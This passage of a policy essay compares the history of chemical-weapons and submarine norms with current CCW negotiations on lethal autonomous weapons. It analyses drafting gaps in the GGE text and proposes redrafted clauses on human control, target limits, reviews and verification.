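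Panke and Petersohn had earlier concluded that the submarine rule was dead. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject that conclusion and similar ones about the norms against torture and mercenaries. They argue that states modify norms, replace them or let them become obsolete, and that poor compliance alone does not prove a norm dead. The Nuremberg judgment offers evidence for both views. In 1946 the tribunal found that Admiral Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated the 1936 protocol, so the rule still counted as law. But it did not base his sentence on those violations, partly because the Americans had used submarines in the same way.

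The disagreement is partly about words, since a rule that everyone breaks in a major war protects few sailors even if a court still cites it. For autonomous weapons, the outcome to watch for is a norm that survives but covers less. "Human control" is vague, and the governments that want flexibility are among the strongest militarily. But the setting is unstable because the technology changes every few months, so Panke and Petersohn's two outcomes don't settle what would happen to the norm.

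### Does each step make the next one easier?

Germany went from irritant shells to chlorine in six months. In China, Japan's army used tear gas in 1937, vomiting agents in 1938 and mustard gas in 1939. Iraq moved from tear gas to mustard gas within about a year in the 1980s. These cases support the idea of a slope from irritants to deadlier gases, and the reasons are partly practical. An army that has used irritants already has trained crews, gas masks, suppliers and some idea of how wind carries gas.

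American forces in Vietnam used the tear gas CS without moving on to lethal gas, which shows that escalation isn't automatic. The three armies that went further wanted something stronger because irritants had failed to break a stubborn enemy. Tear gas may have made lethal gas easier to use, or the same frustration may have led to both.

The norm's longer history counts more heavily against the premise. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, asked why gas came to carry a special stigma among modern weapons, and he answered with a history in which chance played a large part. In the account he gives with Tannenwald, delegates accepted the 1899 ban largely because they thought it unimportant. After the First World War, the chemical industry and the gas services in Britain and the United States exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks to win tariffs and save their budgets,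 and the fear they spread strengthened the demand for a ban.

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and prohibiting its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. Hughes, the US secretary of state, proposed an absolute ban instead. The other delegates agreed because they believed it only repeated the Hague declaration and the Treaty of Versailles. Price and Tannenwald doubt that the bans of the 1920s would have passed without the Hague declaration. Although its drafters could hardly have planned this, a declaration that failed completely in the First World War thus helped to produce a much better rule afterwards.

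The excuses for using gas changed too. In 1915 Germany argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with howitzers. When the US Senate debated the Geneva Protocol, David Reed complained that the treaty would force Americans to bayonet or machine-gun "the next savage race" they fought, when gas could have blinded the enemy for an hour. By the 1980s governments no longer argued like this. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, when it admitted doing so but said that it supported the general rule and had acted in self-defence. Price said on the radio programme BackStory (*Rules of Engagement*) that states which concealed their use of gas reinforced the idea that using it was aberrant.

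In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013), Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann of the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt offer an account of why some disputes strengthen a norm and others weaken it. A government that disputes a norm's application accepts the norm but denies that it covers the case at hand, which usually makes the norm clearer. A government that disputes a norm's validity denies that it should bind anyone, which tends to weaken it. Germany disputed application when it claimed that a cylinder is not a projectile, and the replacement text of 1925 dropped the word "projectiles". It disputed validity when it claimed that gas was no crueller than artillery.

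One of their examples of a useful dispute comes from 2008, after a cyclone struck Myanmar and its military rulers refused foreign help. France's foreign minister, Bernard Kouchner, invoked the "responsibility to protect", a doctrine states had endorsed three years earlier to address mass atrocities. Others objected, and the argument made clear that the doctrine does not normally cover natural disasters.

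Whaling is their example of a dispute that got worse. The International Whaling Commission's 1982 moratorium stopped commercial hunting but still allowed whaling for scientific research, an exception that Japan used to kill hundreds of whales a year and sell the meat. Over time, opponents of the ban went from arguing about exceptions to arguing that the ban itself was wrong. Closing a loophole does not always help, and this one had been keeping Japan inside the agreement. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not for scientific research. Japan started a revised programme, then left the Commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

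Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, tested the distinction on more cases and reached the same result, provided that a dispute over application does not become permanent. The relative power of the challengers also mattered in their historical cases. The dispute over tear gas was nearly permanent, running from 1925 to 1993. It weakened the ban on tear gas, but the ban on lethal gas remained much firmer.

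Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's distinction between disputing how a rule applies and attacking the rule itself works less well when the rule's core is vague. Suppose a government says ten seconds per target is "human control". Formally it is disputing only the rule's application, and it can praise the rule while doing so. But if others accept the claim, the rule no longer requires anything an army would find inconvenient. The postwar reading that left the 1899 ban with nothing to forbid was also only an interpretation. A dispute over application can therefore do as much damage as an open attack on the norm, and people will notice the damage later.

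Whether a violation strengthens or weakens a rule also depends on who responds. *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* (Lesch 2023) uses the torture prohibition to show how international institutions can develop a norm by ruling on violations. The 2021 decision by OPCW members on aerosolised drugs is a comparable case for chemical weapons, though it took nineteen years. After the 2013 sarin attack near Damascus, Price wrote in the American Legion's magazine that violations become routine unless someone upholds the norm. His *The World's Red Line* (2013) contrasts the reaction to Syria with the Reagan administration's mild response to Iraq.

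Six years later, after many more attacks, Price (2019), in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, concluded that the overall trend did not show erosion. He considered the number of attacks alongside other signs, including how other states and institutions responded. Russia's later use of tear gas in Ukraine is a harder test, because it has gone on for years and Russia is a much stronger challenger than Syria. By Price's method, the evidence there is still mixed and does not show a collapse. Other scholars might disagree, since *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025) observes that assessments of how robust norms are vary widely with the theory behind them.

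### How similar are the gaps?

Paragraph 25 of the GGE report avoids the worst mistakes of the 1899 gas declaration because its test is what a system can do. But its exception for a "specific group of targets" is the same kind of gap as those in the declaration, and the phrase "control and human judgment" leaves several more. Governments that want usable variants will find them, so the fourth premise is correct to that extent, but these variants are of a different kind from those of gas weapons.

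Gas is a substance, and negotiators could name each of its few loopholes, such as cylinders, dusts, liquids and shells with added explosive. Later treaties closed most of them. Autonomy is a matter of degree, and an army can increase it with a software update, or give operators less time for each decision, without adopting a new weapon. The First World War has no close parallel to this, except perhaps the claim that an irritant was too mild to be "deleterious".

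Inspection is also harder for autonomous weapons. A laboratory can find CS in soil beside a trench, and anyone could see the cloud at Ypres. If a drone destroys a truck, the crater looks the same whether a pilot or a program chose the target. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, two German political scientists, stressed this in 2020 when they compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones. Landmines take off limbs and blinding lasers destroy eyes, but autonomy produces no characteristic injury, and an autonomous weapon may look just like one that a person steers.

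Germany needed a legal theory to defend its gas attacks because everybody knew what it had done. A government whose drones choose their own targets may not need a loophole, because it can lie and say that an operator approved each strike. Software keeps much better records than gas crews did. An inspector with full access to those records could learn more about a drone strike than the OPCW learned about the grenades in Ukraine, but the records belong to the government under suspicion.

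Gas inspections also have limits, since the OPCW's reports on Ukraine do not identify who used the gas. But the reports established that gas was present on the battlefield, and the rest of the argument could start from there. Investigators can collect nothing at the scene to show that an autonomous weapon was used, unless the drone's memory survives.

The gaps also arose differently. Nothing suggests that anyone at The Hague in 1899 thought of cylinders, whereas the GGE's delegates removed safeguards after arguing about them. Reaching Critical Will reported that before the Group's session of March 2026 some participants were already complaining that agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability was missing. The adopted report left it out too. A government that later fields an unpredictable weapon can argue that the Group considered requiring predictability and dropped it.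 Germany could not argue this about cylinders. By the usual test, a deliberate omission like this is a limit of the agreement, so a government relying on it has a better defence than any gas officer had.

A requirement of "human control" also differs from a ban because it tells states what to do, not only what to avoid. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann expect more disputes over how to apply a norm when it is abstract and when it imposes a positive duty. A human control requirement is abstract and imposes such a duty, so even if every government acted in good faith, the parties would argue about it more than the parties to a gas ban argue about mustard gas.

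### How similar are the motives?

Price and Tannenwald reject the common claim that states could ban gas because it was not very useful, since military staffs repeatedly judged that it would help in particular situations and the argument over its value never ended. Gas still had serious drawbacks. It depended on the weather and slowed the army that used it, and masks protected prepared troops from most of it.

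Autonomy has fewer drawbacks of this sort. It can be added to almost any weapon, it lets a drone finish an attack when jamming cuts the link, and it reacts faster than a crew can. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) called autonomous weapons "uniquely effective" where people cannot survive or cannot react fast enough. The motive to exploit gaps is therefore probably stronger than it was for gas, so the fifth premise is too cautious on this point.

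The threat of retaliation would also restrain states less with autonomous weapons than it did with gas. Threatening to answer gas with gas worked because each side could tell when the other had started using it. If neither side can see how much autonomy the other's drones have, neither can reward restraint or punish its absence, and each has reason to assume the worst and loosen its own controls. Threatening to reply in kind would also deter little, because an enemy that wants autonomous drones will build them anyway.

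In 1939, armed forces were not ready to use gas, which helped keep it off the battlefield. That restraint is also missing for autonomous weapons, because navies and armies already fight with automatic guns and self-steering drones. By Legro's reasoning, this matters more than any treaty wording, because armed forces will defend a way of fighting they have already adopted.

Commanders want weapons they can control, which gives armies a motive to keep people involved that they lacked with gas, at least to the same extent. An autonomous drone that attacks the wrong truck wastes ammunition and may kill soldiers on its own side, so some human control over unreliable machines serves the army as well as civilians. This motive weakens as the software improves, and it does not protect bystanders whose deaths do not harm the army.

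### Submarines, lasers or gas?

Much of the dispute over how to regulate autonomous weapons is about which older weapon they resemble. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) took the ban on blinding lasers as the model, which is attractive because states agreed on that ban within the CCW before the weapon had spread.

Crootof replied that the resemblance is superficial. Drawing on her own historical study and one by the law professor Sean Watts, she listed twelve conditions that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. For example, a ban is more likely to work if the weapon is ineffective, its effects are familiar, other means can achieve the same military aim, similar weapons are already regulated, the ban is narrow, and others can identify violations. For autonomous weapons, she found only one condition that clearly favoured success, the engagement of civil society. Blinding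 lasers met many of the conditions. States knew exactly what they were giving up by banning them, and they could still dazzle an enemy temporarily. She thought autonomous weapons were more like crossbows and submarines, which states had failed to ban.

Crootof's list describes only tendencies. Gas fails some of its conditions, since every major army on the Western Front had adopted it by 1918, yet states banned it in 1925. Her complaint that nobody could say what "fully" autonomous weapons were is also weaker now that the GGE has agreed on a characterization. But the weapons are far more widespread than in 2015, and violations are no easier to detect. She thought states might still regulate autonomous weapons even if they would not prohibit them, as they had with nuclear weapons.

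Rosert and Sauer found that Stop Killer Robots had modelled its main argument, that autonomous weapons could not tell civilians from soldiers, on the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. Better software may distinguish them as well as a soldier does, which would weaken the argument. The argument also depends on a clear category of weapon, which autonomy doesn't provide. Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to argue that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity by reducing people to objects, and to seek a duty to keep human control instead of a ban.

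The advice fits the history of gas better than it fits the history of lasers. Price's account suggests that revulsion did more than wording to keep gas out of the Second World War, and the appeal to dignity is an attempt to create a comparable revulsion. That appeal does not depend on how often the machine errs, but it is open to an old objection. Captain Mahan asked in 1899 why choking a man was worse than drowning him, and a general today could ask why a death that software chose is worse than one that a tired operator approved without looking. Campaigners answer that somebody should at least have to decide, but they have to win that argument on moral grounds. A duty of human control also leads to endless disputes over how to apply it, so the strategy provides a sounder moral basis but a less clear rule.

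The submarine is the most worrying of the available comparisons. Submarines were useful and widespread, obeying the rule took away most of that usefulness, and the rule collapsed at once. The comparison is closest for autonomous weapons that can operate despite jamming, because requiring a human decision in every attack may make the attack impossible. It is weaker for attacks on people in towns. An extra minute of checking there is a much smaller disadvantage than surfacing beside an armed freighter was, so there is some hope that armies would obey a rule requiring it.

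### What is left of the argument

The history of the gas rules does not show that rules on autonomous weapons will erode in the same way. The gas rules eroded but later became stronger, states broke precise rules as well as loose ones, and there is no settled ban on autonomous weapons that could erode. The GGE's text is not binding, and Stop Killer Robots counted barely more than half of the CCW's parties as ready to negotiate on it in August 2026. There is an emerging norm that people should decide on the use of force, and what governments accept now will largely determine how much it requires of them.

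Loose wording rarely makes a government want a weapon, and even exact wording rarely stops one that wants it badly. The comparison does support a weaker claim, that a gap in the rules helps a government that already wants the weapon and still cares what others think, because it gives that government a defence it can make in public. That defence divides states that would otherwise protest together. Britain, for example, abstained on tear gas in 1969 and used a similar defence the next year.

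This effect is likely to be larger for autonomous weapons than it was for gas, because the weapons are more useful, outsiders can see less, and the standard of human control can fall in steps too small to draw protest individually. The effect might not appear if governments came to view killing by machines with the disgust that gas came to provoke between the wars, or if a disaster forced them to agree on what control requires. Otherwise, governments would probably keep affirming human control while accepting less and less of it.

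## How the next text could be made harder to evade

Governments that want to stop human control from shrinking in this way have twenty meeting days over the next two years to write better rules. The CCW's review conference ended in the early hours of 21 November 2026, after hours of night-time negotiations (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It endorsed the September report and told the GGE to write an instrument, but left open whether the instrument would be binding.

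According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the final document schedules Group meetings from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. The Group's chair will brief the CCW's members in November 2027. In 2028 the Group must submit a report that recommends a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

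The mandate goes further than the 2023 mandate, which asked only for "elements", but it does not use the word "negotiate". The Group must also adopt its recommendation by consensus, so one government can stop it from recommending a treaty. The parties could not even agree on an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference.

### The case each side made

| Proposal | What the Group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
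|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A draft protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the committee on new weapons | A draft protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029, report in 2031 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | An instrument of undecided form | 2028 | 10 a year |

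In a working paper of 4 November, the United States argued for a non-binding text, which governments could follow without waiting for ratification and could revise as technology changed. It added that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits, and that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly. The argument about speed is weak, because the American plan would have produced nothing until 2029. The blinding laser protocol came into force less than three years after its adoption, so a protocol drafted in 2027 might have been in force by 2030. Revision wouldn't be that easy either, because if 128 states adopt a text by consensus, they need consensus to change it, whether or not it binds them.

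Russia wanted the Group to remain a forum for discussion because it thinks IHL already covers these weapons. Jurist reported that Russia also raised procedural objections at the conference. IHL does apply, but Austria and Israel disagreed in September about what it requires, and Russia's approach would leave that question open.

Britain, France and Germany took a middle course. At the preparatory committee, according to the United Nations transcript, Britain asked for a mandate that could "command broad support" but did not ask for a treaty. France would have accepted a mandate to negotiate but offered to work towards one that everybody could accept. A working paper by Germany, Belgium, France and Singapore had mentioned Article 8 of the CCW as another option, as Panama's delegate pointed out. Article 8 allows a majority of the parties to call a conference on a new protocol. In August, Stop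 Killer Robots counted 66 of the 128 parties as ready to negotiate, so there may be enough votes to call one. But CCW conferences decide by consensus in practice, so the majority could call a conference and still be unable to adopt a protocol.

Support for negotiations has grown quickly. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the Group's draft, and a year later Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) put the number above 70. During the review conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported a higher figure, but Jurist described the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument, which is a weaker position than the headline implies.

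On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained. This was the most lopsided vote but also the least informative, because the resolution did not specify a binding instrument, so a government that prefers voluntary guidelines could vote for it.

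The majority could leave the CCW and write its own treaty, as the opponents of cluster munitions did. States that use a loophole could then no longer block attempts to close it. But the states with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out, and 日本時事新聞 argues that such a treaty would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons. The Group's wording is likely to carry over to whichever forum governments choose. The Geneva Protocol inherited its disputed wording from a treaty that never took effect, so careful wording matters even in a non-binding text.

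### What the Group cut

The draft contained a paragraph on manufacture and transfer until 3 September. The December version by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) provided that states "shall refrain from manufacturing, otherwise acquiring, stockpiling, or transferring" LAWS that nobody could use in compliance with international humanitarian law. States could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures.

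According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained the deletion by telling delegates that some governments would not accept "shall", because it sounds like a treaty, and that "should" risked weakening duties states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the decision. Armenia had wanted the report to address transfers and the risk that weapons would be diverted to other users.

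The deleted paragraph was weak because it covered only weapons with no lawful use. Nearly every weapon has a lawful use, even if only in an empty desert, so a manufacturer could still have sold a drone that was unsafe in towns. The reason for the deletion is more worrying, because the Group won't settle the legal form of its new text until 2028, and until then every duty it drafts will raise the same choice between "shall" and "should". Delegates could agree to write "shall" throughout and change the verbs at the end if they settle on a non-binding text, though opponents of a treaty would suspect that "shall" would remain.

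The Group also removed a clause that restricted LAWS to "military objects". A government could have chosen whichever meaning of that term suited it. The ICRC describes the clause as a limit to military objectives "by nature", but the December text didn't include those words, so "military objects" could also have meant any object that IHL allows an army to attack. The clause might even have ruled out attacks on people, since a soldier is not an object.

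Another deleted clause required states to review weapons again after significant changes to how they find and attack targets. At the preparatory committee, France listed reviews of modified systems among the missing elements, and the United States said the Group had needed more time on them. France also listed as missing the limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, which supports Hankyoreh 21's account that the Group deleted that safeguard.

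### What the ICRC wants to add

The ICRC proposed two additions in August. One would restore the limit on targets and add the words "by nature" to it. That would bar armies from using autonomous weapons against the civilian pickup trucks that many fighters convert to carry guns, so armies facing such fighters would resist it.

The other addition is a ban on LAWS that target people. It would cover any system "designed or used" so that "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" triggers it, or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously risk violating IHL, since they might kill civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. The ICRC also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals.

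The wording is good. "Designed or used" closes the gap that protects white phosphorus shells, because it covers any weapon that soldiers use against people, whatever its makers intended. The clause about profiles applies to a drone that searches for a human shape without any physical trigger. The likely evasion is for a government to say that its drone targets an object people carry, such as a rifle or telephone, and that the person holding it is incidental. A sensible reader would answer that a profile of a moving rifle represents a person, but an agreed note giving that example would be safer. Motorcycles are a harder case, because an army can legitimately want to destroy the vehicle itself.

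### Definitions, bans and numbers

A broad definition based on what a weapon can do is the best protection against designs meant to evade the rules, and paragraph 25 already has one. The paragraph's weakness is its exclusion for specific targets, which exempts a weapon from every rule in the report, including those on testing and training. Drafters could instead keep the weapon inside the definition and exempt it from particular rules. Phalanx would then need testing and a trained crew but would face no limit on how many missiles it may shoot down.

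Each exemption should depend on what the weapon fires at. An exemption for attacks on "munitions in flight" would not cover a ship's gun that fired at a boat, whereas an exemption for "defensive" systems would. This change would be politically difficult because navies would have to accept that a gun they have owned since 1980 is a LAWS, and they may fear that a later treaty will ban all LAWS.

That fear is the main argument for combining a ban with regulation, which Swiss diplomats call the two-tier approach. Governments can tolerate a broad definition if most of the weapons it covers remain lawful under conditions. But the prohibitions in the September report largely repeat IHL, so they add little to existing law. Adding the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would give manufacturers a reason to describe their drones as vehicle hunters. A false label would gain them much less if vehicle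 hunters also had to obey tight limits on time, area and targets. However, people may assume that any weapon the treaty regulates is approved.

Numerical limits leave the least room for argument, but no single figure suits both a town and the open sea. The treaty could set a ceiling and require the commander to set the figures for each mission within it. However, armies may then routinely use the ceiling as their limit.

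### Understandings, reviews and verification

Recorded understandings can settle the meaning of a vague phrase without lengthening the rule. The Group handled them badly on its last day. According to the United Nations transcript, after the chair explained paragraph 25, Türkiye declared that even clauses containing "must" apply to each state only as far as its existing obligations go. A lawyer can now cite whichever statement helps their case. Explanations that all the parties adopted together with the instrument would carry more weight. But they would take time because each one also needs consensus, and if the list were long, states could argue that anything missing from it is allowed.

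A review clause lets the parties fix a text when technology changes, but under the CCW's consensus rule a state that benefits from a loophole could block the fix. Drafters could make each exemption expire after, say, six years unless the parties renew it by consensus, so the state that wants the exemption would have to persuade everyone else. The serious drawback is that one hostile government could end the exemption for ships' missile defences, and few naval powers would sign on those terms. A compromise would let a two-thirds majority renew exemptions, but the CCW's members would first have to agree to that rule by consensus.

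National legal reviews can catch problems before a weapon reaches the battlefield, without an international body. But Additional Protocol I requires them only of states that have joined it, and some, such as Türkiye, have not. The reviewers work for the ministry that wants the weapon, usually in secret, so reviews are better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate evasion.

Software updates also make it hard to decide when a weapon should be reviewed again. An army that had to repeat the whole review after every update might put off fixing a dangerous fault. If only "significant" changes counted, its own officials would decide which changes qualified. A firmer rule would require another review after any update that adds a type of target or removes a step at which a person can intervene, though it would miss updates that made the software worse at recognising the same targets.

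Verification is currently the weakest tool. The CCW has no inspectors, its support unit gained a single full-time post in November, and Türkiye objects to any requirement to share source code.

States could still make their own records harder to falsify. On the day of a strike, a government could send a neutral office a digital fingerprint of the weapon's log, a short code that is computed from the log but doesn't reveal its contents. If investigators later obtained the log, they could recompute the code, and a mismatch would show that the log had been altered. A government could falsify the log before sending the code, or never hand the log over, and an enemy could estimate from the number of codes how many strikes the government had made. But a commander who wanted to falsify a log would have to do so that day, before knowing which strikes would cause a scandal.

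### One clause, redrafted and attacked

The December draft asked states to ensure that those responsible could adequately anticipate and control the effects of LAWS, "including by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Any limit satisfies this wording, however generous, and nobody in particular has to set it. A tighter version might read:

> Before each use of a lethal autonomous weapon system, a named commander shall set in writing the types of target it may attack, the area and period in which it may attack them, and the maximum number of attacks. The system shall not attack outside these limits.

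This identifies someone to hold responsible and leaves a document for investigators. But a government could evade it within a day. The commander could write "vehicles, the whole province, one month, 500 attacks". A clerk could reissue the order each month. An army could give fifty drones an order each, so that no single limit looked large, or call the destruction of a convoy one "attack". The clause would also endanger ships, because no captain knows how many missiles an enemy will fire. A second version deals with these problems:

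The next text could require a named commander to set in writing, before each use of a lethal autonomous weapon system, the types of target it may attack, the area and period in which it may attack them, and the maximum number of objects and people it may fire at. These limits would have to be no wider than the commander's current information about civilians in the area can justify. No period could exceed 24 hours, and each new period would require a new assessment. Systems that attack in the same area during the same period would share one maximum, whoever commands them. The maximum would not apply to munitions in flight. States would have to keep each order, and the system's record of each attack, for ten years.

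An army could still draw a hundred small areas side by side and send one drone to each, but a commander would have to assess the civilians in each area every day, which is roughly what the drafters wanted. The word "justify" is vague, and a careless commander will claim that yesterday's video was enough. The 24-hour ceiling limits the resulting harm but does not eliminate it. Paragraph 4 would not have saved the American pilot whom a Patriot battery killed in 2003, because the computer misclassified the aircraft as a missile, but the exemption would not have covered that launch.

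The exclusion in paragraph 25 is a bigger problem. If a commander chooses "the armoured company in the wood", the drones may not be LAWS, and none of the five paragraphs would apply. 日本時事新聞 reports that under the adopted text people must also determine the timing of the attack, but a commander could meet that condition by ordering the drones to attack at dawn. The clause could close this gap by covering any weapon that picks its targets from a group, even if a person chose the group. Commanders would then have to add a few lines to the orders for some guided missiles, which seems reasonable.

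The hardest case is a system whose operator has ten seconds to approve each strike. If the manufacturer makes the approval step impossible to remove, the system cannot attack without a person, so it falls outside the definition and an army could use it to evade the redrafted clause. Extending the clause to software that proposes targets would cover this system, along with others like Lavender and Maven, but the Group dropped systems that "support" targeting from its draft in 2024.
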